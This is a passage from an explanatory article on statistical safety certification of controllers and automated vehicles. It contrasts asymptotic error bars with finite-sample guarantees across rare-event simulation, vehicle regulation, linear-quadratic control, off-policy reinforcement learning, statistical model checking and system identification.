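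The theory behind this efficiency is asymptotic in two ways. First, the usual results describe the limit as the event becomes rarer. As the critical wind strength a grows, the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows only in proportion to a, while ordinary simulation needs a number that grows roughly like e^(a²/2). Second, the error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which describes the limit as the number of runs grows.

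Now suppose the car also leaves its lane in winds from the right above 4.8 standard deviations, and nobody has noticed. The true probability of leaving the lane is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The shifted simulation produces such a wind less than once in 10²² runs, so 568 runs would typically give a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷. The estimate is about a quarter of the true value, and the error can't be detected from the data.

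The engineer can protect against this by drawing half the winds from the real distribution. Then no weight can exceed 2, so finite-sample bounds apply. But the engineer would need about 7.6 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure of the overlooked kind, because most of the speed-up came from knowing where the failures were.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to keep much of the speed while avoiding estimates that are too low. It defines a "relaxed efficiency certificate", which allows the estimate to be too high but requires that it is unlikely to fall far below the true crash probability. The certificate still requires the number of runs to grow only slowly as crashes become rarer.

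Arief and colleagues first simulate a wide range of conditions and train a neural network to separate crashes from safe runs. They then extend the predicted crash region until it contains every condition that the safe runs have not ruled out. Finally, they find the most likely points of this larger region and centre importance sampling on all of them. They tested the method on a simulated driving algorithm, among other examples.

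To rule out failures in conditions that nobody simulated, they assume that a more severe condition never turns a crash into a safe run. In the crosswind example, safe runs at 4.5 standard deviations from each side would then rule out failures in all weaker winds. Treating every stronger wind as a failure gives an upper bound of 6.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is about six times the true probability but includes the failures from the right. If the car can fail in a moderate wind but not in a strong one, the assumption is wrong and the bound may be too low. The certificate also assumes that the simulator and its wind distribution are correct.

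### What regulators accept

Regulators generally approve vehicles without requiring the manufacturer to demonstrate a death rate through driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, describes traffic situations such as another car cutting in. In these situations, the system must avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. The tests are pass-or-fail, with no ε or δ, and the regulation combines them with an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes.

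The draft text of a broader UN regulation on automated driving systems takes a similar approach. The manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that the system is safe enough. Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety management, test the vehicle and require reports once it is in service. Simulation results and statistical bounds can be part of the evidence.

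The European Union comes closer to a statistical criterion. Its Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. Showing with 95% confidence that the death rate is below this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. The regulation does not require such a demonstration, and manufacturers propose and justify their own acceptance criteria.

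A standing order from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, including minor ones. Waymo's comparison uses data from these reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses reports from every company to compare the types of crash, but it cannot calculate crash rates because it does not use mileage.

Waymo likewise uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until many autonomous vehicles were on the road. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators would review and change as the evidence grew.

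## When do asymptotic methods work better?

Asymptotic methods work better when a PAC bound would require far more data than an engineer can collect, and when a later test would catch a bad approximation. In several experiments, their error bars were much narrower than those from PAC bounds and accurate enough to use. But they can fail without warning, even with thousands of data points. For some problems, newer methods produce valid finite-sample intervals that are almost as narrow as asymptotic ones.

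### Error limits for a linear controller

Suppose an engineer wants to control a system

xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + wₜ,

where the matrices A and B are unknown and w is normally distributed noise. Linear-quadratic control chooses the inputs u that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. Dean and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, estimate A and B from N short experiments, called rollouts. They then design a controller that is stable for every pair of matrices within a given distance of the estimates. If the engineer sets this distance too low, the controller may be unstable on the real system. If it is too high, there may be no controller that meets the requirement.

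They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, the error in B is at most

16·(σ_w/σ_u)·√( (n + 2p)·ln(36/δ)/N ),

where n is the number of state variables, p the number of inputs, and σ_w and σ_u the standard deviations of the noise and of the random test inputs. In their example, n and p are 3, both standard deviations are 1, and B is the identity matrix, whose norm is 1. With δ = 0.05 and 400 rollouts, the limit is about 6, or six times the size of B itself. The actual error would be below about 0.2 in 95% of experiments. Lowering the proved limit to 0.1 would take 1.5 million rollouts.

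Most of this looseness comes from calculating the limit before seeing any data. Another of their theorems uses the recorded states and inputs and gives a limit of about 0.33 for the same 400 rollouts. However, both theorems need independent samples, so they use only one step of each rollout.

For their experiments, Dean and colleagues therefore turned to the bootstrap, which estimates the error by simulation:

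1. Fit A and B to every step of every rollout.
2. Simulate a new data set of the same size from the fitted model, with fresh noise.
3. Fit A and B again and record how far the new estimates are from the first ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 2,000 times and use the 95th percentile of the distances as the error limit.

The bootstrap assumes that the new estimates differ from the fitted model by about as much as the fitted model differs from the true system. This assumption becomes accurate as the data grow, but Dean and colleagues give no guarantee for any particular number of rollouts.

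In tests with six-step rollouts, the bootstrap limits were typically about twice the true errors. This is not excessive, because a limit that should hold 95% of the time has to be larger than a typical error. Controllers designed with these limits performed modestly worse than controllers designed with the true errors. A controller that ignored estimation error often performed better when it stabilised the true system, but after 60 rollouts it did so in only about 80 of 100 experiments.

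Dean and colleagues refer engineers to the proved bounds instead of the bootstrap for "mission critical systems", where they consider empirical validation insufficient.

### Replacing a policy using old data

In reinforcement learning, a controller is called a policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) considers an engineer who has records from an old policy and wants to find a better one without trying it out first. Importance sampling reweights the recorded trajectories to estimate how a new policy would perform. The paper's algorithm uses a fifth of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to calculate a 95% lower confidence limit on the candidate's average performance. It returns the candidate only if this limit is at least as high as a chosen baseline.

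Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the limit. A concentration inequality, in the same family as Hoeffding's, is valid at every sample size. A t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed, and a bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the data. They call the algorithm "safe" with the concentration inequality and "semi-safe" with the other two, which rely on a false but reasonable assumption.

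One test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine must get up a hill. With the concentration inequality, the algorithm needed 900 trajectories to approve a new policy, or 400 when it also guarded against overfitting. With the bootstrap, it approved better policies after as few as 50 trajectories. The t-test fell between the two.

The allowed error rate was 5%, but the observed rate for all three approximate methods was below 0.6% in Mountain Car and zero in both a small grid world and a problem of choosing online advertisements.

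This evidence has limits. The advertising results come from only ten trials per method. If each trial counts as one sample, that many trials without an error rule out only error rates above 26%. The tested version also reuses old test data in later rounds, so even the concentration inequality loses its formal guarantee after the first policy change. The paper gave an upper bound of 2δ on the probability of ever approving a bad policy in k rounds. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound to kδ, which reaches 100% after 20 rounds when δ = 0.05.

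The approximate methods also benefited from being used to set a lower limit on the policy's performance. Reweighted returns include rare, very large values, and a sample that misses them underestimates performance, which makes the lower limit more cautious. Thomas and colleagues tested this on a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and rose towards 5% as the sample grew to 2,000.

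An upper limit on average damage has the opposite problem, because it comes out too low when the sample misses the rare accidents. For the same gamma distribution, a standard correction to the normal approximation suggests that a 95% upper limit based on 20 samples would be too low about 8% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. In the extreme case, the textbook interval collapses to [0, 0] after a test without failures.

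### What statistical model checkers report

Statistical model checking simulates a probabilistic model many times to estimate properties such as the probability that a network protocol fails or the average energy a device uses. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) examines how 11 existing tools calculate their confidence intervals by default. The paper calls a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is.

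When the user fixed the number of runs, five of the eight tools that estimate probabilities used a sound method. When the user asked for a certain precision and the tool chose the number of runs, only two of ten did. For averages such as energy use, only two tools had a sound method, and it worked only when the quantity had an obvious maximum.

In one example, a rare event with probability 1 in 1,000 accounts for the whole average. After 500 runs, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true average only 39% of the time, because that is the probability that the event occurs at least once in 500 runs. If it never occurs, the interval has zero width and misses the true average.

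The normal interval did much better on typical models. Budde and colleagues tested it on 44 benchmark cases, repeating each analysis 5,000 times with 1,000 runs each time. Its coverage averaged 94.6% and was never below 90.8%.

Coverage was worse when the number of runs wasn't fixed in advance. A common procedure recalculates the normal interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough. In the worst benchmark case, its coverage was 72.3%. Results that happen to be similar make the interval narrow, so the procedure tends to stop when it has underestimated the spread. Chow and Robbins proved in 1965 that its coverage approaches the nominal level as the requested width shrinks to zero, but this doesn't guarantee the coverage at any particular width.

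Estimating a probability with a finite-sample guarantee takes almost no more data than estimating it with an asymptotic one. To estimate any probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, an engineer needs 9,604 runs by the normal approximation, which is asymptotic, and 9,701 by the exact Clopper–Pearson method, which has a finite-sample guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality, which several of the tools use, gives the same kind of guarantee but requires the 18,445 runs calculated earlier because it is loose.

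Averages are harder to estimate precisely. With Hoeffding's inequality, the tool failed to reach the requested precision within ten minutes in 39 of the 44 cases. Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality when the number of runs is fixed. It bounds the whole distribution of results and gave intervals about 1.7 times narrower than Hoeffding's.

If a quantity has no known maximum, as with the repair costs discussed earlier, sampling alone can't give a valid upper limit on its average. A lower limit is still possible if the quantity is never negative. Budde and colleagues replace the largest results with zero (the top 4.3% for 1,000 runs and 95% confidence) and then take the average. This lower limit is valid at every sample size, but its accuracy guarantee is asymptotic, since it approaches the true average only as the number of runs grows to infinity. In their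 tests, ten times as many runs reduced the gap between the limit and the true average by a factor of 2.6 on average.

### Intervals from betting

Betting-based intervals remain valid even when the decision to stop collecting data depends on the results so far, provided the measured quantity has a known range. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed them for averages of results between 0 and 1.

To test whether the true average could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with $1. Before each result X, the gambler chooses a stake λ, and the result then multiplies their wealth by

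1 + λ(X − m).

The stake can depend on earlier results but must be small enough that wealth never becomes negative. If m is the true average, the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth in a fair game ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. The engineer therefore rejects m if the gambler's wealth reaches 1/δ dollars, and the confidence interval consists of all the values not rejected. Because the inequality covers the whole game, the engineer can look at the interval after every run and stop at any time.

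The rule for tests without a failure is a special case. Let X be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. A gambler who always bets everything on success multiplies their wealth by 1/(1 − m) with each successful run. After M successes, the wealth reaches 1/δ if (1 − m)ᴹ ≤ δ, which is the condition used earlier to certify a controller. A single failure would bankrupt this gambler, so practical methods bet less on each run.

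If the engineer fixes the number of runs n in advance and chooses the stakes well, the interval extends about

σ·√( 2 ln(2/δ)/n )

to each side for large n, where σ is the standard deviation of the results. Hoeffding's interval has the same formula with σ = ½, the largest possible value. If the real σ is 0.05, betting needs about a hundredth as many runs for the same precision. The gambler doesn't need to know σ in advance and can estimate it from earlier results.

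The betting interval is about 39% wider than the normal one at 95% confidence, but only 10% wider at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 7% wider at δ = 10⁻⁹. The normal approximation therefore saves little data at the confidence levels common in safety claims. An interval designed for checking after every run is somewhat wider.

### A confident region around the wrong model

In system identification, the unknowns are usually model parameters, and their standard confidence region is an ellipse or ellipsoid. Garatti, Campi and Bittanti (2004), in *Assessing the quality of identified models through the asymptotic theory*, show how this region can be misleading even with 10,000 data points.

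In their simulated system, the input u affects the output y through a quantity v:

vₜ = 0.7·vₜ₋₁ + 0.3·uₜ₋₁, yₜ = vₜ + eₜ + 0.5·eₜ₋₁,

where e is noise with variance 1. A feedback loop sets u equal to a reference signal minus y. The reference signal is random but tiny, with a variance of one millionth. Garatti and colleagues fitted a model with the correct structure and calculated its 99% region by the asymptotic formula. The fitted model was far from the true system, but the region was small and centred on the fitted model.

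The feedback caused this. Without a reference signal, the input is just the output with its sign reversed, and a second model explains the data equally well:

vₜ = −0.5·vₜ₋₁ − 0.9·uₜ₋₁, yₜ = vₜ + eₜ − 0.7·eₜ₋₁.

In this model, the input initially pushes the output in the opposite direction, so a controller based on it could make the real system unstable. Only the tiny reference signal distinguishes the two models. Given its variance, 10,000 data points favour the wrong model about 47% of the time, and reducing this to 1% would take about 12 million points.

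The asymptotic theorem is correct for this system, since coverage eventually approaches 99%. At 10,000 points, however, the formula measures only how quickly the fit worsens near the estimate, so it can't account for an equally good model further away.

Garatti and colleagues also identify when the formula remains reliable with uninformative data. The models that fit equally well must form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, whatever the input signal. The ellipse then stretches along that set, so the engineer can see that the data are poor. Most standard model types meet this condition if the input doesn't depend on the output. Some still meet it under feedback, but Box–Jenkins models, which describe the effects of the input and the noise with separate parameters, don't, as in the example. When Garatti and colleagues repeated the experiment without feedback, the estimate was again poor,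 but the region was wide enough to include the true system.

Engineers can use this result to decide which model types to prefer, but it does not give a finite-sample guarantee. The supporting theorem is asymptotic and assumes that the true system is among the candidate models.

### Exact regions from flipped signs

*Sign-Perturbed Sums* (Csáji, Campi and Weyer, 2018) constructs a confidence region for model parameters that has exactly the stated coverage at any sample size. The noise distribution can be unknown and can change at every step, but the noise must be independent across steps and symmetric about zero.

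Suppose the output depends on the last two inputs through two unknown parameters. To decide whether a candidate pair of parameters belongs in the 95% region, the engineer follows four steps:

1. Subtract the candidate's predictions from the measured outputs to get the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by the corresponding inputs, add up the results and measure the size of the sum.
3. Flip the signs of the residuals at random and calculate the size again, for 99 different sets of random signs.
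4. Reject the candidate if the original sum is among the five largest of the 100.

If the candidate is correct, the residuals are just the noise. Flipping the signs of symmetric noise doesn't change its distribution, so the original sum is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and the engineer rejects the true parameters exactly 5% of the time. Conformal prediction relies on a similar ranking argument. If the candidate is far from the truth, the residuals still contain part of the inputs' effect. This effect accumulates in the original sum but largely cancels after random sign changes, so the original sum tends to be larger than the others.

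The sign-perturbed sums method needs only slightly more data than a method that knows the noise distribution. For normally distributed noise, the F-distribution gives an exact confidence region. The sign-perturbed region's area was 20% larger than that region's with 25 data points and 6% larger with 200. Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024) proved in *Sample Complexity of the Sign-Perturbed Sums Method* that the region's diameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the asymptotic ellipse's does. Their proof needs stronger assumptions than the coverage guarantee, including a limit on how heavy the noise's tails are.

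Coverage is no longer exact if the noise is not independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between successive noise values, the nominal 95% region contained the true parameters 88.8% of the time, about the same as the asymptotic ellipse at 88.3%. Flipping signs in blocks of ten steps raised the region's coverage to 94.4%. For independent noise, the block version keeps its exact guarantee, but its region was about 9% larger.

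Many systems also depend on their own past outputs, which contain past noise. *Signed-Perturbed Sums Estimation of ARX Systems* (2024) extends the method to a common model of this kind. It proves exact coverage at every sample size and strong consistency, an asymptotic property meaning that the region eventually excludes every wrong parameter value.

*Perturbed Datasets Methods for Hypothesis Testing and Structure of Corresponding Confidence Sets* (Kolumbán, Vajk and Schoukens, 2014) shows that the region for such systems can have separate pieces. This makes it harder to design a controller that works for the whole region, but separate pieces can also be the right answer. In the feedback example, a region with one piece around each model would have shown the engineer that the data were not enough to distinguish the models.

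### What finite-sample theory takes from asymptotic theory

Researchers now have finite-sample error bounds for many kinds of linear system, including some whose full state engineers cannot measure. Szentpéteri and Csáji point out that most of these results assume a specific noise distribution, often a normal one.

These bounds are useful for showing how the amount of data needed depends on the system. In the linear-quadratic example, A and B have n(n + p) unknown entries and each rollout gives n measurements, so the number of rollouts must grow at least in proportion to n + p. The proved bound grows at that rate. It also shows that A is easier to estimate when the noise and inputs strongly affect every part of the state.

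Researchers still need asymptotic theory to judge whether a bound is tight. The benchmark is the Cramér–Rao bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator can have, which least squares reaches asymptotically under mild conditions. In the linear-quadratic example, the asymptotic distribution gives a 95% error limit for B of about 3.6/√N. The limit that uses the recorded data is about 6.6/√N, which is within a factor of two of the best possible limit. The one calculated in advance is 123/√N, which is more than 30 times too large.

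### Which tasks tolerate an approximate error rate?

An approximate error rate is acceptable if a later step would reveal a mistake before it could hurt anyone. The answer therefore depends on the task:

| Task | Result of a wrong error rate | Is an approximation acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an experiment | The data are less informative than planned | Yes |
| Comparing methods in simulation | The engineer may choose the second-best method | Yes |
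| Tuning a controller in simulation | The controller may fail its final test | Yes, if the final test uses fresh runs |
| Tuning on the real machine | The machine may try a dangerous setting | No |
| Certifying a finished controller | An unsafe controller may enter service | No |

Tuning in simulation and tuning on a real machine need different treatment because a simulated crash is harmless. The unsafe settings that SafeOpt tried in the earlier experiment, for example, would have been dangerous on a real machine.

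An engineer can use both asymptotic and PAC methods on the same controller. They might design a linear-quadratic controller with bootstrap limits and then certify it with the holdout method, which remains valid even if those limits were wrong. Advertisers can be less cautious, because a poor policy loses some revenue and they can replace it.

This approach depends on being able to test the finished controller safely. If the engineer has no accurate simulator and a failed test could destroy the machine, the error bounds used in the design are the main evidence of safety. The engineer then needs a finite-sample guarantee, even if it makes the controller more cautious.
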